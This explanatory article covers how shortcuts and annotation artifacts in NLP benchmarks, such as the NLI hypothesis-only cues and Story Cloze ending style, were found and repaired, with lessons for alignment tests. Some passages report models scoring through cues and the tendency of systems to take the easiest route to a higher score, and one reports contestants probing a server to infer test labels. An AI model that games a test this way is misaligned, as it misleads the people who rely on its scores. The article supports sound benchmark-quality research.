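# How shortcuts in machine learning benchmarks were found and repaired, and what alignment benchmarks can borrow

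## Shared tasks, benchmarks and shortcuts

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, with a rule for scoring the answers, that machine learning researchers use to compare systems. A shared task is a competition built on a benchmark, in which one group publishes data and a metric and many teams submit systems for the same problem. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) also apply the term to "challenges" and "evaluation campaigns". They note that some shared tasks date back to the 1980s, and they counted 67 at three natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020.

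Programs could partly solve some of the best-known benchmarks using cues unrelated to the skill being tested. They could often judge whether a sentence followed from a premise without seeing the premise, and could identify synthetic speech partly from the silence in the recording. Tests of honesty and safety for AI systems run the same risk.

### How a shared task runs

SemEval, a long-running series of contests on the meaning of language, follows the usual cycle. For the 2027 edition, would-be organizers had to submit proposals by 13 April 2026, and independent experts reviewed them. Sample data were then due in July, training data in September, and finished test data, for internal use only, by 1 December. Evaluation runs from 10 to 31 January 2027, papers are due in February, and the teams meet at a workshop in the summer. Each accepted task also has its own call for teams. The call for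 a 2027 task on how word meanings change over ten historical periods lists the data (about 120,000 human annotations for 140 words in six languages), the metric for each subtask, a registration page and the dates.

Organizers divide their data into three sets. Teams fit their systems to the training set, which includes the right answers, called labels, and check their progress on a smaller development set. Organizers release the test set without labels, and a server scores the predictions that teams upload. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one full round, on detecting polarizing posts in 22 languages. The organizers split 110,656 labeled texts into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for testing. During development, the leaderboard was open and each participant could submit up to 999 times. In the test phase, the organizers closed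 the leaderboard, allowed five submissions and counted only the last.

The limit on submissions is tight because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. In *StanceEval 2026*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) describe a contest on whether Arabic tweets favor or oppose a given topic. They threw out entries that had probed the server repeatedly to infer the labels, entries that relied on hand-labeling the test set, and entries from unregistered teams. That left 21 of 28 teams in the ranking on one track and 13 of 19 on the other.

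After the contest, the organizers write an overview paper with the data, the baselines, the ranking and an account of what worked. Naseem and colleagues had over 1,000 participants and ranked the 67 teams that submitted a paper on their system. The next edition is the natural time to fix flaws in the benchmark. The first StanceEval, in 2024, trained and tested systems on the same three topics, so nobody could tell whether a good system would also do well on a new one. The 2026 edition kept the old tweets for training and tested systems on three new topics.

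SemEval requires organizers to check agreement between annotators, clear licenses, resolve privacy concerns, and supply a baseline system, such as random guessing or always choosing the most common label. It does not require them to check whether some trivial feature gives the answer away. Practice outside contests is no stricter. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice data sets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

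### Who gains and who loses from a report

Organizers build, release and maintain the benchmark. They know the data better than anyone and hold the test labels, so they are in the best position to find a flaw. A flaw also hurts them the most, because it casts doubt on a ranking they published and they have to repair the benchmark. They can gain something from the repair, since SemEval requires a reason for rerunning an old task and accepts a new form of evaluation as one.

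Participants want to rank well. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 66% of participants tended to tune their systems to the contest's metric rather than to a real application, and 40% said they always did so. About 70% tended to report positive results over negative ones. A team that notices a giveaway cue during the contest therefore has a motive to use it and keep quiet. Once the results are out, the motives change, because reporting the cue damages the teams whose systems relied on it and gives the writer a publication.

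Outside users are everyone else who relies on the scores. There are many of them because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out, researchers typically work with benchmarks they did not build. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 describes how a hidden flaw misleads these users into concluding that one model is more capable than another, or one training method better, when the winner may only have exploited the flaw more. Reporting the flaw spares them further mistakes like this, but it undermines whatever they have already built on the old scores.

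### Shortcuts and artifacts

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark without using the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. An artifact is a pattern in the data that results from how people made it and predicts the label, which makes a shortcut possible. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses "artifact" for the patterns that paid crowd workers leave when they write many test sentences to order and rely on habits to finish quickly.

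For example, suppose a team wants to test whether a model knows simple facts. Its writers produce ten questions, each paired with one answer that the model has to label true or false. They write the true answers carefully but rush the false ones. The team then shuffles the ten items and puts six in the training set and four in the test set.

| Set | Question | Answer | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
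| Train | Why is the sky blue? | Air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more strongly than long red ones. | 12 | True |
| Train | Does water always boil at 100 °C? | No, it boils at lower temperatures at high altitude. | 9 | True |
| Train | Which planet is the largest? | Jupiter, by a wide margin. | 5 | True |
| Train | Can people see the Great Wall from the Moon? | Yes, on clear nights without a telescope. | 7 | False |
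| Train | What is the capital of Australia? | It is Sydney. | 3 | False |
| Train | How many legs does a spider have? | Six legs. | 2 | False |
| Test | Why does the Moon have phases? | We see different shares of its sunlit half as it orbits. | 11 | True |
| Test | What causes the tides? | Mainly the Moon's gravity, and partly the Sun's. | 8 | True |
| Test | Where do wild penguins live? | Near the North Pole. | 4 | False |
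| Test | Which gas makes up most of the air? | Oxygen, of course. | 3 | False |

The rule "eight words or more means true" fits five of the six training items and all four test items. Anyone who sees only the test score of 100% will conclude that the model knows about tides and penguins. The test set doesn't reveal the shortcut because the same writers wrote all the items with the same habits, and a random split leaves those habits in both sets. If we reword the four test answers so that the true ones are short and the false ones long, without changing any facts, the length rule gets all four wrong, while a person who knows the facts still gets all four right.

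More data of the same kind would not have exposed the rule either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, an early general account of the problem. They sort the rules a model might learn by which data the rules work on. Some fail even on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on new items from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works.

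In their demonstration, a small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position, and it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the objects were in other positions.

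The effect is just as clear at full scale. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about rooms shown in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates but about other rooms. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. The training had exposed the model to patterns in the generated questions that also appeared in the test.

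### The cue, its use and the inflated score

Three separate claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the data contains a cue. In the table, length predicts the label, and anyone can establish that by counting words, without running a model. The second is that a particular model uses the cue, which takes an experiment on that model, such as rewording the answers. The third is that the model's score is higher than its skill justifies. Showing this requires comparing that score with the model's score on items where the cue doesn't help.

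Gururangan and colleagues moved quickly from the claim that data sets contain artifacts to the claims that trained models exploit them and that scores are inflated as a result. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, disputed the claim that models exploit the artifacts. They took items that simple models could label correctly, in most cases from one part of the text alone, and edited the other part so that the correct label changed. A model that saw the whole text gave the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the eighth. So the model could have ignored the rest of the text but mostly did not. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the exercise on more tasks and data sets and found that some models do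 rely on artifacts, depending on the task and the data, so the claim that a model exploits them needs separate evidence in each case.

A model can also use a cue without gaining any points, as when it judges the answers about tides and penguins by their length but already knows the facts. A cue that no current model uses is still worth removing because, as shash42 argues, once people start training systems to raise a score, they and their systems tend to find the easiest way to do it.

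A model that answers correctly after seeing only part of an item may not be using a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes much of the knowledge the question was meant to test. They therefore ask the model to guess the question too, and count a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guess is wrong. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that when models that write out their reasoning see only the options, they recall facts and eliminate options, but also use cruder tricks.

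People confuse artifacts with two other flaws, contamination and wrong labels. Contamination means that the model was trained on the test items, whereas an artifact helps even with items that no model has seen. An artifact can also run through a data set in which every label is right, as in the table, while a wrong label is a mistake in one item. The distinction affects how to read a score, because Balepur and colleagues found in an audit of 12 benchmarks that contamination tends to raise accuracy and badly written questions tend to lower it.

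### Accuracy, AUC and equal error rate

Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, and it means little without a chance baseline. The length rule gets nine of the ten items in the table right, or 90%, while coin-flipping would average 50%. With four options per question, guessing would average 25%. When one label dominates, the baseline is the score for always giving that label. One StanceEval topic, a reform of the Saudi school year, had 312 test tweets, and 70.2% of them opposed the reform, so a program that always answers "against" would be 70.2% accurate without reading any tweets.

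Such imbalances can make results hard to interpret even after a careful redesign. Albalawi and colleagues expected new topics to be harder the less they resembled the training topics, but the best system scored 0.94 out of 1 on the two unrelated topics and 0.90 on the related one. The organizers suspect several causes, including the imbalanced labels, and say that their design cannot separate the effects.

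AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. Here the score is the number of words, and the true answers are the positives. Five true and five false answers make 25 pairs. The true answer is longer in every pair but one, where the true answer about Jupiter has five words and the false answer about the Great Wall has seven. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. A score with an AUC far below 0.5 can also be used to predict the label, because the rule can be reversed. For example, scoring the same answers by shortness gives 0.04.

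Equal error rate (EER) does use a cutoff, the one where two kinds of error are equally frequent. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), for a contest on recognizing disguised voices, defines them as false alarms and misses. Call an answer true if it has six words or more. One false answer in five gets through (the Great Wall), a false alarm rate of 20%, and the rule rejects one true answer in five (Jupiter), a miss rate of 20%. The EER is 20%. Lower is better, and 50% is chance. In small samples the two rates may never quite meet, and *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) then takes the cutoff where they are closest and averages them:

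EER = (false alarm rate + miss rate) / 2

Researchers who separate bona fide speech (recordings of a real speaker) from spoofed speech (synthetic, converted or replayed imitations) routinely report equal error rate (EER), for good reason. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), which describes a team's entry in a contest on detecting fake speech, gives both accuracy and EER for ten detectors on the same data. One detector had higher accuracy than another (77.25% versus 73.12%) but a much worse EER (42.70% versus 19.43%), which means the first detector's scores barely separated real voices from fake ones.

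## Hiding the first sentence: language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers treated the task as a test of general language understanding, since comparing two sentences seems to require knowing what both mean. In 2018, several groups deleted the premises from the two most popular data sets. Ordinary text classifiers still chose the right label for 52% to 69% of the hypotheses, compared with about a third for guessing.

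### Three hypotheses for every caption

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was built from photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, each saw a caption (the premise) without its photo and wrote three new ones (hypotheses), one definitely true (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (a contradiction). For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," the worker wrote the entailment "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for any of them.

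The method gave 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any comparable earlier resource, balanced across the three labels. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair in about a tenth of the dataset, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs. But checking pairs one at a time can't reveal an artifact, because an artifact is a pattern across many pairs and doesn't make any single pair wrong.

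One hint in the first results was that a simple classifier relying on single words and word pairs scored 78.2%, slightly ahead of the best neural network at 77.6%. The creators called it surprising that the classifier did so well without representing how the two sentences line up. They had even criticized an older data set, SICK, for spurious patterns caused by its partly automatic construction, but they did not report a run without the premise.

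MultiNLI followed in 2017. It used the same writing method with premises from ten genres, including fiction, phone calls and government documents. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest held that year using the data set. Three of the four organizers had also built MultiNLI. Systems had to turn each sentence separately into a list of numbers before comparing the two, because the organizers wanted to measure how well those numbers captured meaning. The "matched" test set drew on the same five genres as the training data, and the "mismatched" test set drew on five new ones.

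All five teams beat the baseline of 67.0% on the matched set, and the best entry scored 74.9% on both sets. Because scores barely fell on the new genres, the organizers suggested that the systems had learned representations of meaning that did not depend on any one style. But workers had written the hypotheses for all ten genres under the same instructions, so systems that had learned the workers' habits could also have kept their scores on the new genres.

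### A classifier that never sees the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses and labels alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against about 35% for the same baseline, so the cues were almost as predictive after the change of genre. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

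To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as expected by chance, and rises as they occur together more often. The researchers added 100 to the raw counts so that a rare word could not top the list by luck.

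The words suggest the tricks workers used to write quickly. For entailment, they replaced something specific with something general, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are signs of that label, as are vague amounts such as "some" and "at least". For neutral, they added a detail that the caption did not mention, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite", or a reason beginning with "because". For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or an activity that rules out most others, which makes "sleeping" a strong sign of contradiction. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the original photos show dogs.

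Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

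The instructions may have caused some of these habits. They showed a caption about two dogs running through a field, with the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first contains two of the entailment giveaways, and the second adds a purpose, a common mark of neutral hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set in two. Items that fastText labeled correctly without the premise were "easy", and the rest were "hard". They retrained three strong published models (DAM, ESIM and DIIN) with both sentences and scored them on each part, giving these accuracies in percent:

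| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They concluded that models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The drop of about 20 points or more is good evidence that the cues help models, but weaker evidence that the models use little else. The premise-blind classifier scores 0% on the hard part by construction, so a model that scores 70% there must be getting a lot from the premise. The hard part also consists of items where the usual cues are missing or misleading, so a model that gives the cues even a little weight will do worse there than on a data set without cues.

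Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of unlabeled text. It scored 91.7% on all of SNLI and 82.7% on the hard part. They also built a harsher subset, keeping only items where every telltale phrase points to a wrong label. In one item, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman with no chest hair wrangling "his way" through it. The right label is entailment, but "no" usually goes with contradiction and "his way" with neutral. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on such items and 98.9% on items where every telltale phrase points to the right label.

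Deleting the easy items would not clean the data. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a cue for those labels. Deleting easy items would also discard sound inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing the cues across labels and released the hard subsets.

One of the co-authors, Samuel Bowman, had led the work on SNLI and helped to build MultiNLI, so he was helping to expose a flaw in his own data sets, three years after SNLI came out. Others found the flaw independently. Poliak and colleagues, whose study comes next, credit an unpublished student course project with the same discovery about SNLI, and note that Masatoshi Tsuchiya also reported similar results in 2018.

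### Ten data sets compared

A baseline that ignores the premise is easy enough to run on every data set. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) took InferSent, a standard neural model for the task, removed the half that processes the premise, and trained the rest on ten data sets. They grouped the data sets by how they were made. In "elicited" data, a person writes the hypothesis to fit a label. In "judged" data, a program pairs the sentences and people only label them. In "recast" data, a program converts a data set built for another purpose into inference examples.

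| Data set | Type | Labeled pairs | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.28 | 69.00 | 34.72 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.45 | 55.52 | 20.07 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.44 | 86.57 | 21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.48 | 61.11 | 3.63 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |
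| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.04 | 66.56 | 6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.26 | 62.61 | 5.35 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |

With the first sentence hidden, the model still beat guessing the most common label on six of the ten data sets: SNLI, MultiNLI, SPR, FN+, SciTail and JOCI. How people made the data partly predicts the size of the gain. SNLI had by far the largest gain, and the two elicited data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, had the largest relative gains. The judged data sets gained at most 6.5 points. However, SPR, which was not elicited, gained more points than MultiNLI, and Poliak and colleagues did not see a general trend by method of construction.

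The four data sets with no gain are also the four smallest, so a neural classifier may not have had enough examples to learn their cues. Results on SICK support this explanation. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on other data sets. Its AUC was 0.85 on SNLI, 0.63 on SICK and 0.51 on JOCI. The classifier beat chance on SICK, so SICK does contain cues like SNLI's. A classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, slightly worse than chance, so cues learned from one benchmark can make a model's predictions worse on another.

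The leaks also differ in kind. FN+ replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements produced broken sentences such as "That is the road the system works", so a classifier could predict the negative label from poor grammar. SPR asks whether someone or something in a sentence has a certain property. The classifier could correctly label experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this the same sort of flaw, since it is real knowledge about the world, but those items still don't test inference from a premise.

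### A test for single words

Percentages alone are a poor guide to which words matter, because a word that occurs once always goes with a single label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes frequency into account. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. With three balanced labels, each should then turn up a third of the time alongside any word. For a word seen n times, a share p of them with a particular label, the test computes

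z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

where p0 is the share expected without any cue, here 1/3. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z tells us how many such deviations separate the observed share from the expected one.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, counted words in a large part of SNLI's training data and found "sleeping" 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. That is about 1,467 contradictions, whereas an even split across the three labels would give 582. The z-score for this difference is (0.84 − 0.333) / sqrt(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,747) = 0.507 / 0.0113 ≈ 45.

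Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, and with so many, some will look skewed by luck. They therefore divided their significance level of 1% by 28,000, which puts the bar at a z of about 5. "Sleeping" clears it easily. "Nobody" is more lopsided, with 93% contradictions, but rarer, at 592 occurrences, and gets a z of 31. "Consuming" occurs ten times, eight of them in entailments. Its z is about 3, so it fails the test despite a share close to that of "sleeping". (The formula is only approximate for so few cases.)

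The test also catches common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, it is enough that 36% of those occurrences share a label. In SNLI, the highest scores for neutral belong to "for" and "to", which nobody would pick out by eye. To see whether such words affect a trained model, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs. The model's probability for the matching label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z scores than for words with low ones. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

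Collecting more data won't help if the bias stays the same. Their argument uses a simplified case with two labels. Suppose a word is equally common with both, but whenever writers are about to use it with the second label, they discard the sentence with probability r and start again. For every sentence that survives with the first label, 1 − r survive with the second, so the first label's share is 1/(2 − r). If writers discard half of such sentences, the share is 2/3, however many sentences they write. A larger data set only makes the skew easier to detect and for a model to learn.

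One can dispute the starting assumption, because it treats a correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews as an artifact even though the word is useful for sorting real reviews. Gardner and colleagues answer that whether a program should use the word depends on the goal. A sorting program may use it, but a test of understanding has to control for it, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a bad review.

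### What a failed baseline leaves open

Once the baseline was popular, builders of new data sets began to cite a low score as proof of quality. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a data set can have a low score and still contain a shortcut. They made a version of SNLI in which the premise was just the name of the right label, and every hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on it, but a model that sees both fields can get every answer right by copying the premise.

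Looking at the premise alone would expose that trick, so they built a subtler version with six code words. They put A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. The labels rotate in the same way for pairs that start with C and E. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither code word alone helps predict the label, but the two together always determine it.

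They then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, another pretrained language model, was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the first classifier's errors. For example, with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed the prediction from entailment to the correct label, contradiction. In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling.

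Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a human. That is debatable, since people do smile at cameras, and a person who had to guess might reason the same way. Either way, a low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues still recommend partial-input baselines as a sanity check, and see no way to list every trick a model might use. Researchers can search more widely, including for cues that combine both sentences, and report a low score as the absence of one particular flaw.

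*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces inference data about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It concludes that the data set is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The second conclusion goes too far, for the reason Feng and colleagues gave. The scores are also F1 scores, which can fall below a third when a model keeps giving the same label. In addition, the models are general instruction-following ones. Unless someone first trains them on the hypotheses, they cannot learn the writers' habits, and a low score means little.

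### Whether full models ignore the premise

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high hypothesis-only score that models given both sentences don't use the premise. As described in the previous section, Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing the premise so that the right label changed. Rudinger had also co-written the study of ten data sets, so this objection came partly from the group that had popularized the baseline.

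Srikanth and Rudinger compare a language inference model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. If we hide part of each example, the person has to cheat, but it doesn't follow that they would cheat if they could see everything. In one test item, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field and the hypothesis described her riding it in a desert, so the correct answer was contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise so that she was riding the ox in the Sahara, and left the hypothesis alone. The correct answer became entailment, but a model that uses only the hypothesis would still answer contradiction.

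RoBERTa followed 90% of the edits that turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% of those that turned a neutral pair into an entailment. A model that treats both sentences as a collection of words and short phrases scored only 16% on the edited SNLI items, so the edits did more than introduce new telltale words.

This refutes the claim that such models ignore the premise, but the paper's title overstates the result by saying that they "can ignore context, but they don't". RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 73% across the six kinds of edit to SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of that gap may arise because the edited sentences are harder, but it is consistent with the 75.8% that Liu and colleagues measured on items with misleading phrases. Most likely, these models do use the premise but are also influenced by the cues, which decide perhaps one in five or six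 of the items where the two conflict. Srikanth and Rudinger themselves accept that artifacts can produce models that rely on crude rules. HANS, a 2019 test set written to make such rules fail, had already shown this.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the distinction outside language inference, to AI judges that read the record of a failed AI agent and say where the error occurred. Here too, a predictor that sees only part of the record can show that a cue exists. To test whether a judge follows the cue, the study moves the cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

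### Attempts at repair

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) collected 8,500 training pairs with MultiNLI's method and 8,500 with each of four alternatives. In the first alternative, writers saw a whole paragraph as the premise. In the second, they edited a copy of the premise already in the text box, and in the third, they edited a similar sentence from elsewhere. In the fourth, they had to write a sentence that was true of only the first of two similar premises, or false of only the first.

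All four new methods weakened the link between words and labels, and editing a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. But models trained on the new data did no better on eight other language tasks than models trained on data from the old method. Models trained on Adversarial NLI, which paid writers to fool a model, did no better either. The study collected no test sets and measured only how useful the data was for training, so its results don't count against using the new methods to build tests.

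Other researchers have kept the data and changed the training. Zhang and colleagues weighted each training item by 1/P(label | hypothesis), estimating the probability with a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. An item whose label is obvious from the hypothesis gets a weight of about 1, while an item whose true label the classifier gave a 5% chance gets a weight of 20. They softened the weights somewhat, because a small error in a tiny probability changes the weight greatly. With one such setting, a model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, where the old cues mislead. It fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI's own matched data, where the cues help, so the method would look harmful if judged only on the original benchmark.

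New models can still learn the cues in SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to items that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. That model's strongest cues for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", similar to those found in 2018.

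### Hypotheses written by language models

Three language models wrote hypotheses that leaked the label more than those of SNLI's hurried workers. Proebsting and Poliak (the latter had led the study of ten data sets) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and had each write hypotheses for a share of the same captions. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone reached 72% accuracy on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

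The models were more repetitive than the workers. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" and Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times each. On the z test, "swimming" scores about 159 in GPT-4's data, compared with 45 for "sleeping" in SNLI. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the longer account of the work, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) limited a simple classifier to the ten most informative words. It still scored more than 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

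The models' hypotheses also shared patterns with the workers'. A classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its 72% on new human ones. Wrong labels can't explain the leak. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, and GPT-4's data set, which leaked the most, also had the most accurate labels. They agreed with 94.3% of its labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's.

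They studied unfiltered output, and newer models may write more varied sentences. But part of the problem was the prompt. Several giveaway words came from its worked example about the two dogs, the same example that Gururangan and colleagues suspected of priming the workers. "There" became a sign of entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" a sign of neutral in Llama's, and "couch" a sign of contradiction in Mistral's.

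## The same test on stories and images, and the rebuilt data sets

Researchers can run a partial-input baseline on any task whose items come in parts. In story completion, they hide the story and show only the possible endings. In questions about pictures, they hide the picture. In the first versions of both tasks, models could often find the right answer from the remaining part alone. Some of each data set's creators then collected new data, so scores can be compared before and after the repair.

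### Choosing an ending without the story

In the Story Cloze Test, a system reads the first four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two one-sentence endings. In one story, Dave has taken Gina's new pencils, and she marches to his desk and starts yelling. The right ending is "Gina was very angry" and the wrong one is "Gina was very calm". Nasrin Mostafazadeh and others introduced the test in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016).

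As a precaution, the test's creators had the same crowd worker write both endings for a story, so differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer. Each ending had to make sense on its own and use a character from the story. Three other workers then rated every completed story, and the creators kept only the clear cases. People got all of these right, while the best of the creators' programs scored 58.5%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. The creators concluded that the test would evaluate story understanding effectively. But their training data consisted of complete stories with no wrong endings, so programs trained on it couldn't learn what wrong endings look like, and the programs' low scores were poor evidence that the endings contained no giveaways.

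LSDSem 2017, a workshop on the meaning of language, used the test for its shared task. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) reports that all eight teams beat the previous best score and that a team from the University of Washington won with 75.2%. In a longer paper, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), the winners explained how little of this result depended on the stories. They trained a simple classifier on the development set, which did include wrong endings. The classifier used the length of an ending, short runs of words or parts of speech, and runs of four characters.

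Judging one ending at a time, the classifier was right 64.5% of the time. In the contest it saw two endings and exactly one was right, so whenever it gave both the same label, it reversed the one it was less sure of. That raised its accuracy to 72.4% without the story. To use the story as well, the team trained a language model on about 100,000 stories and computed, for each ending,

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

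The ratio is high when the story makes an ending much more likely than it would otherwise be. Choosing the ending with the higher ratio gave 67.7% accuracy. Adding the language model's probabilities to the style classifier gave the winning accuracy of 75.2%, so using the story added 2.8 points to what the classifier achieved from style alone.

The same people wrote the right and wrong endings, so the leak must have come from what they were asked to write. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun, and they used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and", and were slightly longer (8.75 words on average against 8.47). Schwartz and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two kinds of right ending. Workers who wrote a whole story used 11 words for the last sentence, more than workers who finished someone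 else's story, and a classifier told the two kinds apart 68.5% of the time.

Better instructions may prevent some of this. Writers for COPA, an older test of common sense, were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, although Schwartz and colleagues note that the test is also much smaller, with 1,000 examples.

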